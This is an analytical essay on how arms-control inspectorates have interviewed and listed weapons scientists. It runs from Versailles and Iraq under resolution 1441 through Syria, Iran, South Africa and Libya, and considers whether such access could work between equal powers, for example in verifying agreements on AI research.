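# Interviewing and listing weapons specialists: why intrusive access has mostly been imposed, and whether equals could accept it

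## What access to people means in arms control

States that accept limits on a weapon usually have to let inspectors check that they comply. Most of this checking involves entering buildings, counting equipment, reading records and taking samples. Sometimes inspectors also seek access to the scientists and engineers who did the work, and the rules for this vary widely. In November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which let inspectors question any Iraqi they chose in private. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) reproduces the full text. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors question plant staff, but only with a representative of the inspected state in the room.

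The Council gave an order to a state that had lost a war, while the Convention is a bargain that binds every member equally. Strong rights to question people have mostly come from such orders, or from states that were giving up a weapons programme, but it is not obvious that they have to. If the United States and China ever wanted to check each other's work on advanced semiconductors, each would need much of what the other's specialists know, and neither could order the other to make them available for questioning.

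### Why inspectors want people

A state can scrub a laboratory and burn the papers, but the staff still remember what they did there. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Its *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that documents alone were unlikely to expose a hidden programme, since a state can destroy, withhold or forge them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, had the same experience. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from an American national laboratory, a veteran of the IAEA's inspections recalls a drawing of an Iraqi centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. His team included some of the best centrifuge experts in the world, but they could not make the details fit together. Iraq took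 two years to produce the man who understood the design, and he explained it in five minutes. The veteran reckons that access to the right people from the start would have cut about four years of work on the centrifuge programme to about four months. That is a guess in hindsight, but a colleague who had conducted dozens of the interviews agreed.

Interviews can also correct the written record in the state's favour. Iraqi progress reports contained false claims of success, and inspectors learned from the people involved which failures were real and which were part of a cover story. For a long time the IAEA team refused to believe that two Iraqi groups with related tasks had never worked together. The inspectors accepted this after they put both groups at one table and saw how much they hated each other.

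Testimony is weak evidence on its own. UNMOVIC found that inspectors left the same interview with very different ideas of what the person had said, and that vague questions asked in the hope of a lucky answer produced nothing useful. Interpreters made matters worse. In the investigation of Iraq's nerve agent VX, interviews helped identify gaps in Iraq's declarations, but inspectors also needed purchase records and chemical samples to settle the matter. Interviews mostly help inspectors decide where to look next or whether to believe a document.

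### Interview rights and personnel declarations

An *inspectorate* is the body that carries out inspections. It may be an international organisation, such as the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), or a team sent by the other party to a treaty. *Personnel access* is any right an inspectorate has to question people or to learn from the state who they are.

Access to people has two parts. An *interview right* is a right to question people, as distinct from a right to enter places or read records. A *personnel declaration* is a list that a state hands over of people who work or worked in a given field. The declaration can take three forms. A headcount gives only the number of people, such as 400 on a production line. A coded list lets the inspectorate follow "engineer 37" from one year to the next without learning who she is. A list of names lets the inspectorate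 identify and find each person.

Neither right is the same as whistleblowing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, distinguish interviews from whistleblowing by intention. A whistleblower means to reveal a violation, while an interviewee may reveal one unintentionally, for example by contradicting a colleague. Interviews and whistleblowing can still help each other. The same paper suggests regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees as a way to stop a state from silencing whistleblowers. If everyone has such meetings, nobody stands out for having had one.

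Espionage also differs from an interview right because an intelligence service can work without the other state's cooperation and prefers to work without its knowledge, whereas interviews take place openly, under rules the state knows. The two categories overlap in the literature. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists interviews as one of 28 ways to check limits on AI research, but also counts interviews with researchers among the tools of human intelligence. Inspected states also conflate inspection with espionage, either deliberately or out of real suspicion. Iraq complained that its inspectors cared more about gathering intelligence than about disarmament, and UNMOVIC later made it a rule to accept intelligence from governments but give none in return.

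Inspectors also talk to staff and officials during ordinary site visits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, facility staff brief the inspectors on arrival, for three hours at most. State representatives may accompany the team, and inspectors ask them to explain anything on the site that looks odd. None of this gives an inspector the right to pick out an engineer and question her. In Iraq, UNMOVIC also distinguished interviews from discussions with site managers. *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (UN News, 2002) describes one such interview in December 2002, when a team inspecting Baghdad Technical University asked for a particular scientist and questioned him at length, with his consent, apart from the rest of the visit.

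### Six questions that measure intrusiveness

Two clauses may both grant "interviews" and have little else in common. Six questions bring out the difference.

1. Who chooses the person? If the state chooses, it can send someone with a rehearsed story. Iraq did this in the early years, and by the account of the IAEA veterans in the PNNL conversations it hurt Iraq as well, because its spokesmen did not really know the subject and their mistakes created new contradictions for the inspectors to chase.

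2. Who is present? The usual extra person is a *minder*, a representative of the inspected state who sits in on the interview. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told reporters in January 2003, in remarks that RFE/RL carried, that interviews with minders present were "not useless", but that in the past people had faced intimidation. A minder can have a more respectable purpose. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the interviewers.

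3. Where does the talk take place? It could be the engineer's own office, the inspectorate's premises or a foreign country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes neutral locations together with guarantees of safety. Distance may do less than it promises. One of the IAEA veterans never believed that Iraqis would talk freely abroad while their families stayed behind, and resolution 1441 did in fact allow inspectors to help relatives leave as well.

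4. May the state refuse, and may the person? These can have different answers. Iraq had no right to refuse a private interview, but as UN News reported in *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews*, two people whom UNMOVIC wanted to see would not talk without a witness, and the interviews did not happen. An inspectorate can rarely tell whether such a refusal is free. The IAEA veteran remembers Iraqi officials who apologised again and again because one man simply did not want to meet him. When the two finally met, the man berated him for the whole meeting, and the inspector concluded that the anger was genuine.

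5. Must the state declare names? Here it matters how far back the list goes, and whether it covers a whole field or only a weapons programme. The answer also bears on the first question, since a right to choose anyone is worth little to an inspectorate that does not know who exists.

6. Does the other side owe the same? This is *reciprocity*, the condition that each side grants the other the access it demands. It changes nothing for the person in the chair, but it matters a great deal to the government that has to decide whether to sign.

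A hypothetical engineer, Vera, illustrates how much the answers matter. She runs a reactor at a pesticide plant. Ten years ago she spent two years at a military research institute.

In the mild version, which is roughly the Convention's, inspectors come to the plant and ask to speak to whoever runs the reactor. Vera's government has given them no list of names. She talks to them with a ministry official beside her. They ask why the plant replaced a filter in the spring, and she explains. When they ask about a customer, the official objects that this has nothing to do with the inspection. The team leader disagrees, so the question goes to the government in writing, and the government answers it in Vera's place. If the official had refused to let her speak at all, the inspectors could have done little on the spot except record the refusal in their report. Nobody mentions the military institute.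 Next month the same organisation may send a team to a plant in any other member state and ask the same things.

In the severe version, the government has had to hand over the names of everyone who ever worked at the institute, so the inspectorate knows about Vera before it has heard of the pesticide plant. It asks for her by name and chooses a hotel in a foreign city. She flies there with her husband and children. No official from her country is present. For two days the inspectors ask about the institute and her former colleagues, and they use her answers to decide whom to ask for next. Her government cannot stop the interview. Vera may refuse, but she knows that the inspectors would probably blame her government. She also knows that when she comes home, someone will want to hear what she said. No engineer in the inspectors' countries has to go through anything similar.

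The severe interview will often produce more information, but not always, since a frightened engineer in a foreign hotel may say less than a calm one at her plant. It also exposes far more than the question at hand, including Vera's whole career, her colleagues and any trade or military secrets she knows. A treaty could mix severe and mild answers among the six. For example, it could let the inspectors choose the person but give them only coded lists, or let them meet her without a minder but only at her workplace.

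### Imposed, volunteered and negotiated access

The rules a state lives under depend heavily on how it came to accept them. *Imposed access* is access that a victor or the UN Security Council orders and that the state has no legal right to refuse. Tucker recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that the first inspection mandate for Iraq was part of the cease-fire conditions the Council set after the country's defeat in 1991. The Council issues such orders through a *Chapter VII resolution*, a binding decision under the part of the UN Charter that deals with threats to the peace. Sanctions or military force may back it. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a resolution, so the Council cannot impose access on the United States or China against their will. UNMOVIC itself thought its powers in Iraq were an unlikely model for future inspections.

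*Volunteered access* is access that a state offers when it is giving up a weapons programme and wants to be believed. UNMOVIC contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. A government in that position has reason to let inspectors interview the people who can answer their questions, because an unanswered question counts against it.

*Negotiated access* is access set out in an agreement that binds all its parties alike, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Everyone who helps to draft such a clause knows it will apply to their own engineers, and drafts accordingly. One result is *managed access*, rules that let the inspected side shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. A plant might cover a machine unrelated to the treaty or switch off its computer screens, provided it finds another way to show inspectors what they came to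 check. This works better for rooms than for people. The state can't physically shield part of what an engineer knows, so it has to limit the questions instead. Baker and colleagues propose a narrow scope for interviews, agreed by both sides in advance. Someone in the room has to enforce that limit, and the obvious candidate is a minder. But a minder who protects trade secrets may also frighten the engineer, which is one of the harder problems in the subject.

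The three categories have no sharp boundaries, because consent comes in degrees. Iraq in the autumn of 2002 is an example. In talks in Vienna it had accepted all the inspectors' existing rights without conditions, and on 8 October Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, wrote to an Iraqi general asking him to confirm a list of practical arrangements. One was that the inspectors would choose the manner and place of interviews. So far this resembled a negotiation. A month later the Security Council, in the text printed by the Arms Control Association, complained that Iraq had not confirmed the arrangements as set out in the letter. It declared the letter's contents binding and demanded that Iraq confirm, within seven days of being notified, that it intended to comply. Iraq accepted on 13 November, five days after the vote.

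Iraq agreed to access twice, the second time under an explicit warning of "serious consequences". Its access still counts as imposed because the resolution legally bound Iraq whether or not it agreed. South Africa's inspections, by contrast, rested on its own offer, which it would have withdrawn by refusing them. Pressure is a poor way to tell imposed access from voluntary access, since a state that volunteers may also be under a lot of pressure.

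Iraq's consent still mattered, however, even though the country had a legal duty to give access. UNMOVIC concluded from its work in Iraq that even a united Security Council backed by military force depended on the host country's cooperation.

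## Access imposed on defeated and sanctioned states

For most of the twentieth century, victors did not write down a right to question a defeated state's weapons scientists, even though such a state could hardly bargain. The Allies left it out of the peace terms they imposed on Germany in 1919, and after 1945 they occupied the country and could summon people without it. The UN Security Council wrote its fullest interview right in 2002, for Iraq. Iraq then opened nearly every building the inspectors asked to see, but most of the scientists they wanted to meet alone declined.

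### Germany after two defeats

Articles 203 to 210 of the Treaty of Versailles set up inter-Allied commissions to supervise the disarmament of Germany's army, navy and air force. Their members could travel anywhere in the country as often as they liked, and Germany had to pay their costs and supply the documents and information they asked for. Article 172 gave the German government three months to disclose how it had made its explosives and poison gases. But the duty to explain fell on the government. Under Article 206 a German official sat alongside each commission to receive its questions and obtain the answers, and no article let Allied officers choose a chemist at a gas works and question him directly.

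The treaty did demand people for war crimes trials. Articles 228 to 230 obliged Germany to hand over anyone the Allies accused, and in February 1920 the Allies presented a list of more than 800 names. Germany refused, and the Allies gave way and let a German court in Leipzig try a few of the cases instead. Allied troops held only the western edge of the country, so seizing the accused would have meant a new invasion.

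*Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Squassoni, 2003), recounts the argument of Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN's first inspectorate in Iraq. He argued that the inter-war inspections had failed in Germany and that coercive disarmament by an international body would fail in Iraq too. He was too pessimistic about Iraq, where UNMOVIC later credited the monitoring system with showing that chemical weapons production had ended in 1991.

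In July 1945, with Germany under Allied occupation, the British took ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. They held them there for six months and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. On the evening of 6 August the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Some did not believe it, and Heisenberg at first greatly overestimated how much uranium such a bomb would need. The recordings are among the best evidence of how far Germany had been from a weapon. Farm Hall involved custody and eavesdropping rather than a right to interview, but it let the British hear what the scientists said to each other when they thought nobody was listening, which a formal interview might have missed.

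The Allied Control Council, through which the four occupying powers governed Germany, issued Law No. 25 on scientific research in April 1946. It banned applied research in listed fields, including nuclear physics, and required permits and reports for other work. The law covered research and the institutes that did it. The occupiers did not need it to question anyone, since they controlled the police, the borders and the scientists' jobs. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than two thousand German specialists to its own territory, many with their families.

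Defeat alone therefore only partly explains how much access the victors gained. In 1919 the Allies had defeated their enemy but did not control its population, and they got access to documents and sites. In 1945 they also controlled the population, and they took the weapons specialists themselves.

### How the right grew in Iraq, 1991 to 2002

Like Germany in 1919, Iraq in 1991 had lost a war but still had its own government in Baghdad. Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, called for on-site inspection of its chemical, biological and missile programmes by a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which UNMOVIC later replaced. The resolution covered weapons, materials and places, but did not mention interviews.

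The right to conduct interviews came a month later, in a document Iraq had agreed to. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes an exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq, finalised on 18 May 1991, that gave inspectors free movement and the right to copy records, take samples and conduct interviews. Iraq had little choice about signing, but the interview right still came directly from its agreement.

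Resolution 707, adopted that August, responded to Iraqi concealment by demanding unconditional access to areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles. It also required Iraq to answer the inspectors' questions fully and promptly. As at Versailles, the duty to answer fell on the government. Resolution 715, adopted in October, approved plans for long-term monitoring, which Iraq did not accept until late 1993. None of the three resolutions required interviews to be private.

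In practice it seldom was. Squassoni lists the presence of Iraqi minders, bugged hotels and tip-offs before short-notice inspections among the major problems of the 1990s. Even so, UNSCOM's 1999 report to the United Nations Security Council listed interviews with Iraqi personnel as one of its five main forms of work.

Two developments made testimony more valuable during the 1990s. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons, along with the records, so nobody could fully reconstruct from documents what had existed. The people who had carried out the destruction became the main remaining witnesses. Then in 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq admitted that it had been hiding things, and UNMOVIC dates a shift towards investigation from that point, with more interviews and specific procedures for conducting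 them. The regime later lured Kamel back to Iraq, where gunmen killed him. Any scientist invited to talk privately with the UN in 2003 would have known about his death.

UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and none returned for almost four years.

### What resolution 1441 added

Paragraph 5 of resolution 1441, in the text printed by the Arms Control Association, gave inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access to all officials and other persons" they wished to interview. Inspectors could choose how and where to hold each interview, inside or outside Iraq, and they alone decided whether an Iraqi official could attend. Paragraph 7 required Iraq to give them "the names of all personnel currently and formerly associated with" its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and the associated research, development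 and production facilities.

These terms were close to the severe end on all six questions in the previous section. The inspectorate chose whom to interview, where, and who else was present. It could work from a list that went back to the start of each programme. Iraq got nothing comparable in return. The resolution also invited other governments to recommend people to interview and the conditions for the interviews, which is unlikely to have eased Iraqi fears about who was behind the questions.

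Some of the wording was weaker than it looks. Paragraph 5 required "unconditional", immediate and unrestricted access to buildings and records, but for access to people it replaced "unconditional" with "private". The omission alone proves little, but interviewees did go on to set conditions. The paragraph also placed its duty on Iraq, so an individual scientist had no obligation under it to say anything, and Iraq could claim to have complied by telling him where to report for an interview.

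Under the letter from Blix and ElBaradei that the resolution made binding, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate provided escorts to help the inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview. So although the inspectors had the right to interview people without any official present, they would often have to go through officials to reach them.

### The lists of names

UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the names in December 2002, and Iraq answered by the end of the month with a list that Squassoni puts at about 500 experts. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) judged the response inadequate because it left out people Iraq had named in earlier declarations. By Squassoni's account, IAEA inspectors in the 1990s had uncovered a nuclear programme that employed thousands of scientists, which was another reason to doubt that 500 names came close to "all personnel".

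Iraq then extended the missile list and said it was ready to do the same in the other fields. In February it handed over the names of people who had taken part in secretly destroying weapons in 1991. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* puts the final total at 31 lists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed prohibited materials.

UNMOVIC could catch the first omission only because it had inherited seven years of Iraqi declarations and UNSCOM's own files. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, delivered to the Security Council on 7 March, Blix (2003) argued that if Iraq could still say in such detail who had destroyed the weapons, it must also have records of how much they had destroyed. The lists thus helped inspectors ask for documents as well as people. Blix's inference is fair but not certain, because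 Iraq could have compiled the names from memory.

The lists came too late for their main purpose. Anthrax was one of the biggest open questions, and the inspectors left Iraq before they could interview the people on the lists who had destroyed it.

### Requests and refusals

The right to private interviews led to no private interviews in the first two months. On 25 January 2003, according to a joint press statement from the IAEA (2003) and UNMOVIC, an IAEA team flew by helicopter to a site in northern Iraq to interview a man in private. He declined, and the team questioned him with an official of the Monitoring Directorate in the room. Two days later another man arrived for his UNMOVIC interview at the Al Hayat Hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on keeping a witness. By 28 January, according to the IAEA (2003), UNMOVIC had asked for 16 private interviews and held none.

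Iraqi specialists and UN inspectors disagreed about more than the presence of witnesses. UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003) reports that a biologist and a missile expert both arrived for interviews in February, but neither interview went ahead. The biologist objected to the location and form of the interview, and the missile expert objected only to the form. In March a chemical researcher wanted the interview taped, and UNMOVIC would not proceed. Blix treated taping and minders as much the same problem. A tape would let the authorities hear everything later, but an interviewee could also want one for protection, as proof that he had given nothing away.

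Iraq's government made the first concession at talks in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, when it promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Shortly before Blix and ElBaradei returned on 8 February, it told UNMOVIC that three people who had earlier refused had changed their minds. The timing suggests that neither the refusals nor the reversals were purely personal decisions.

UNMOVIC's running totals were as follows.

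| Point in 2003 | Private interviews requested | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | none held | IAEA |
| End of February | 28 | all refused at first, three later agreed | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 people had accepted, 7 of them in the past week | Blix |
| Withdrawal, 18 March | 54 | 14 held | Arms Control Association |

About a quarter of all requests succeeded, but the success rate rose sharply over time. Every attempt in January failed. Squassoni places five of the 14 private interviews in February and nine in March. A March press statement from the IAEA and UNMOVIC reported nine private interviews since 28 February and five attempts that failed because of the interviewee's conditions.

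The IAEA did somewhat better than UNMOVIC. Squassoni reports that it held more than nine private interviews in February alone, mostly with people from the centrifuge programme. Some of these were tape-recorded, so the two inspectorates' figures are not quite comparable. The IAEA seems to have accepted imperfect conditions rather than forgo interviews, while UNMOVIC held out for its terms.

The private interviews that did happen were long. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that three held without an Iraqi witness lasted about four hours with a senior scientist and about two and a half hours each with a missile expert and a chemical engineer. Even so, Blix told the Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence on anyone inside Iraq.

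Inspectors gained access to buildings far more easily than they obtained private interviews. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. At the end of February, after more than 550 inspections, it reported that all of them had been without notice and that Iraq had given prompt access in virtually all cases. The right to enter a building and the right to see a scientist alone came from the same sentence of the same resolution, backed by the same threat. Once a guard obeys an order to open a gate, inspectors can see what is inside. But ordering scientists to speak freely doesn't ensure that they will, especially when the order comes from a government they fear.

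### No interview took place abroad

Nobody used the resolution's most drastic power, the right to take people out of the country with their families. By the end of December Iraq had agreed that weapons scientists could leave if they chose to. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still working out the practical arrangements. On 7 March Blix said he intended to request interviews outside Iraq shortly, but the war began less than two weeks later.

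Part of the delay came from doubts about interviewing scientists abroad. Blix maintained that it was not the UN's role to entice defectors or abduct people. An interview in Cyprus or Vienna would free a scientist from the minder for an afternoon, but the scientist would then have to go home or leave Iraq for good. Squassoni reports that some observers thought only permanent asylum could outweigh the fear of later reprisals, and UNMOVIC could not grant asylum. Duelfer thought that UNSCOM could have accounted for Iraq's weapons quickly if it had been able to hand out 100 American residence permits. A bill in the US Senate would have offered visas to Iraqi weapons scientists, but the inspectors had none to offer during their months in Iraq.

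Duelfer's proposal would probably have encouraged witnesses to say more, but it would not necessarily have made their accounts more reliable. Someone who hopes to get a new life by talking has a reason to make his knowledge sound important. Squassoni noted in October 2003 that critics were already questioning how far American assessments of Iraq's weapons had depended on defectors.

### What stood behind the order

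In the 1990s the pressure on Iraq came largely from trade sanctions. Tucker describes disarmament as a key requirement for lifting them. Iraq's incentive to comply weakened as it stopped believing that compliance would end the sanctions. It often complained that inspectors would want more whatever it did, and that the process served to prolong the sanctions indefinitely. Several members of the Security Council were tiring of the sanctions, and Iraq took advantage of this.

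By late 2002 Iraq was under pressure from the prospect of invasion. Kerr (2002), in *UN Weapons Inspections Begin in Iraq*, reports that Iraq accepted resolution 1441 one day after its parliament had voted to reject it. Blix thought that strong outside pressure might well explain why UNMOVIC had fewer problems with access than UNSCOM. The interview figures fit that view. Acceptances rose from zero as American and British forces gathered in the Gulf, and most came in the last weeks before the attack. The timing does not prove that the military threat caused the rise, because Iraq became more forthcoming in several areas at once and Blix was pressing the matter in Baghdad. But the rise cannot be explained by a change in the legal text, which stayed the same from November to March.

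The threat of war was poorly suited to enforcing the interview rules, because few governments would start a war over a chemist who wanted his interview taped. The resolution made any failure to cooperate fully a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations, and it recalled earlier warnings of serious consequences. Governments and officials disagreed over what that meant. Kerr quotes Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, calling for "zero tolerance", while ElBaradei said that inspectors would go to the Council if they saw a pattern of non-cooperation. Squassoni observes more generally that once the penalty for non-compliance was war, some Council members no longer wanted to treat minor violations as non-compliance.

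It was also unclear whether a scientist's refusal counted as Iraqi interference, which inspectors had to report to the Council. On 7 March, after more than two dozen people had declined a private interview, Blix said that Iraq had sometimes tried to attach conditions to inspection rights but had not so far persisted in any. He evidently did not count interviewees' conditions as Iraq's. An official who wanted to obstruct the interviews could therefore do so most safely through the interviewees, since an honest scientist who was simply frightened would have behaved the same way.

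American investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Many of the people who would not talk alone in January 2003 may have had nothing to hide and refused only out of fear. That weakens the case for treating refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, even under an order as strong as resolution 1441.

*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) records that the last inspections took place on 17 March, staff withdrew on 18 March and the war began on 19 March. By then, the right to private interviews had existed for a little over four months, and UNMOVIC had been able to use it for about six weeks.

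### Syria, 2013

The Security Council also ordered access to people in Syria. In August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a plan brokered by Russia and the United States, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. Resolution 2118, adopted on 27 September, required Syria to allow "immediate and unfettered access to individuals" whom the OPCW had grounds to believe were important to its mandate.

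Syria's government had volunteered to disarm under threat, without having lost a war to the states that wrote the clause, and the Council then made the terms compulsory. The clause goes well beyond the Convention's rule on questioning plant staff, because it let the OPCW ask for individuals wherever they worked. But it is much less detailed than resolution 1441. Paragraph 7, which contains the clause, does not say that interviews must be private, who chooses the place or whether the person may travel abroad. It also does not require Syria to list the people who had worked on its chemical weapons. Syria could grant "unfettered" access to a scientist and still send an official to sit beside him, and the text would not clearly settle whether this was allowed.

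### Iran: an order without a defeat

Iran is the better test of what an order can do alone. It had not lost a war when the Security Council demanded access to its scientists, and it denied having a weapons programme to give up. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 stated that Iran "shall cooperate fully" with the IAEA, including by "providing access without delay to all sites, equipment, persons and documents" that the agency requested. Economic sanctions backed the demand.

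Michal Onderco and the legal scholar Dan Joyner disagreed over how much the clause added. Onderco thought it fairly clearly let the agency ask for access and required Iran to give it. Joyner (2013), answering Onderco's question in *Question on UNSCR 1929*, wrote that the IAEA's authority comes only from its statute and its safeguards agreements, under which states let the agency check their nuclear material. In his view, the Council could place duties on Iran but could not enlarge the agency's mandate. He read the clause as an order to cooperate with whatever the IAEA was already entitled to do. Any other reading, he argued, would have obliged Iran to do anything the agency asked.

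The Iraqi precedent weakens Joyner's broader claim but supports his narrower one. In resolution 1441, adopted in 2002, the Council set out new powers for the IAEA as well as for UNMOVIC and called them "revised or additional authorities", so it plainly thought that it could grant them. It wrote nothing similar in resolution 1929 in 2010. The access clause of that resolution mentions "persons" once, in a list between equipment and documents, and does not specify whether an interview is private, where it takes place or whether Iran must name anyone.

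Iran saw the demand as a security question as well as a legal one. The IAEA had long wanted to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past weapons work, and Iran had refused. The Security Council had named him on its public sanctions list in 2007. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists, and a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who was also on the 2007 list, survived a bomb attack. Iran blamed Israel. After the last of these killings, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers had probably used its sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists to choose their targets.

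That accusation remains unproven, but others shared the worry behind it. In 2013 Blix told Bloomberg that an inspectorate could hardly have decent relations with a country that suspected its inspectors of collecting information about suitable targets (a reader posted the story beneath Joyner's reply). Squassoni reports that some of Iraq's claims in the 1990s about inspectors gathering intelligence, in some cases to help direct air strikes, turned out to be true. For a state in Iran's position, a list of scientists could put lives at risk even if every inspector behaved properly, because the state could not control who else read it.

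In May 2015, during the final weeks of talks on a nuclear agreement, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly ruled out interviews with the country's scientists. He said he would not let foreigners question them, which he compared to interrogation. The agreement that Iran reached with six powers that July contains long provisions on enrichment, monitoring and access to suspect sites, including a procedure that could take up to 24 days to settle a dispute over a site. It contains no right to interview scientists. The six powers included all five permanent members of the Security Council, which had voted in 2010 for resolution 1929 and its demand for access to "persons". They gave up that demand in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear material and access to places. Resolution 1929 lapsed when the agreement took effect in January 2016.

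Iran's scientists were no safer afterwards. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh outside Tehran in November 2020. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it killed more than ten nuclear scientists, including Abbasi. Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Later that year, inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities, but not to the enrichment sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. A second war followed in February 2026, and the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum in June.

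Resolution 1929, which demanded that Iran give access to "persons", may be back in force. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause of the 2015 settlement that restored earlier UN resolutions if a party reported serious non-compliance, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. The three states hold that the resolution binds Iran again. Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the three European states had broken the agreement themselves and so had no right to invoke the clause, and that the Security Council's powers under the settlement ran out in October 2025. Russia and China are permanent members of the Council, so either can veto a new order.

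## Access volunteered by states giving up weapons

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. He invited the IAEA to check, although no resolution required him to. South Africa had not broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons, because it joined only after dismantling its own.

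A state that volunteers access may still face consequences if it refuses. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected South Africa, Iraq and Libya for the IAEA, calls the usual arrangement a "transparency visit". Kelley (2023) explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the visit is informal and that both sides can call it voluntary, even where the agency finds that the state has broken an agreement. In March 2004 the board of the IAEA (2004) welcomed Libya's "voluntary decision" to sign a stricter inspection agreement, in the same resolution that found Libya had violated its existing one.

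### South Africa, 1993

The IAEA made three main visits to South Africa between April and August 1993. Many of the inspectors came straight from Iraq and expected to be lied to. The South Africans had watched the agency blow up buildings in Iraq and did not want the same treatment. Kelley (2020) writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that both sides relaxed within a day or two. South Africa agreed to give the agency full access to most records and to people for interviews.

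Inspectors could check the uranium by comparing measurements with the enrichment plants' operating records and logbooks. But NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023) notes that South Africa said it had destroyed all the weapon components, including drawings and software. The agency therefore depended heavily on the people who had built the bombs to find out how they had worked. Some were scientists from the Atomic Energy Board, which ran the early programme, and others were mechanical engineers from Armscor, the state arms maker, which took it over around 1980.

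Few people could interview them about bomb designs, because the IAEA must not spread such knowledge among its staff. Kelley was the only employee with a weapons clearance from his own government, so the two sides agreed that he would conduct every interview in which design details came up. A Russian contractor with a suitable clearance helped in June. Some inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons pressed the South Africans for design information anyway. Kelley could not pass on the details even to the IAEA, so he gave its director general a summary, and the agency had to trust him on the most sensitive part of the investigation.

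The two sides agreed in advance that inspectors would not ask about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. They excluded suppliers because the programme had broken sanctions and answers about them might have led to prosecutions of people still in South Africa. Kelley considers the limits reasonable and says people occasionally ignored them in private conversation.

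The ban on supplier questions may have done more harm than it seemed to at the time. In 2004 South African police seized equipment for a Libyan centrifuge plant at an engineering firm near Johannesburg, and one of the businessmen convicted in the case had earlier supplied South Africa's own nuclear programme. Asking about suppliers in 1993 might have drawn attention to such people, but it might also have made the engineers much less willing to talk.

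The scope of the weapons programme was clear within six months. South Africa had built six devices and left a seventh unfinished, and the IAEA found its declarations correct as far as it could tell. Kelley spent about 30 working days in the field on the weapons. Checking the uranium accounts took far longer, and the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Nobody is likely to reconstruct a full list of the people the inspectors met, because the agency lost most of its daily records, and in 2009 a clerk destroyed some that had resurfaced.

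### Libya, 2003 to 2008

Libya approached British intelligence in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. In October, American and British agencies arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted and searched. American and British teams visited Libyan weapons sites that month and again in December, and talked to the people who ran the programmes. On 19 December, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The IAEA began its own inquiry only after this announcement.

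Libya gave the IAEA a four-page timeline covering more than 20 years of secret work, which left much to explain in person. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), the IAEA's May report to its board, credited Libya with making senior personnel available. Inspectors held long discussions with the heads of the nuclear programme and usually received clear answers. A second report of the same title, from August, describes a visit to a welding institute near Tripoli that had equipment suitable for making centrifuges. Inspectors met the staff and took samples to check that no centrifuge work had been done there.

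Libya was less willing to hand over paperwork. Kelley, one of two inspectors who handled the weapons question, never received any of the political documents he asked for. He thinks officials were mainly hiding evidence of corruption. This would help explain why they talked so freely, since an official can describe a purchase in conversation without mentioning who took a share of the money. Without the documents, the agency could confirm less of what people told it.

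Libyan officials often attended the meetings. When the inspectors met missile engineers, some of their hosts from the nuclear programme left the room. Kelley had the impression that the missile engineers did not want those hosts there, because the two groups had competed for money and disliked each other.

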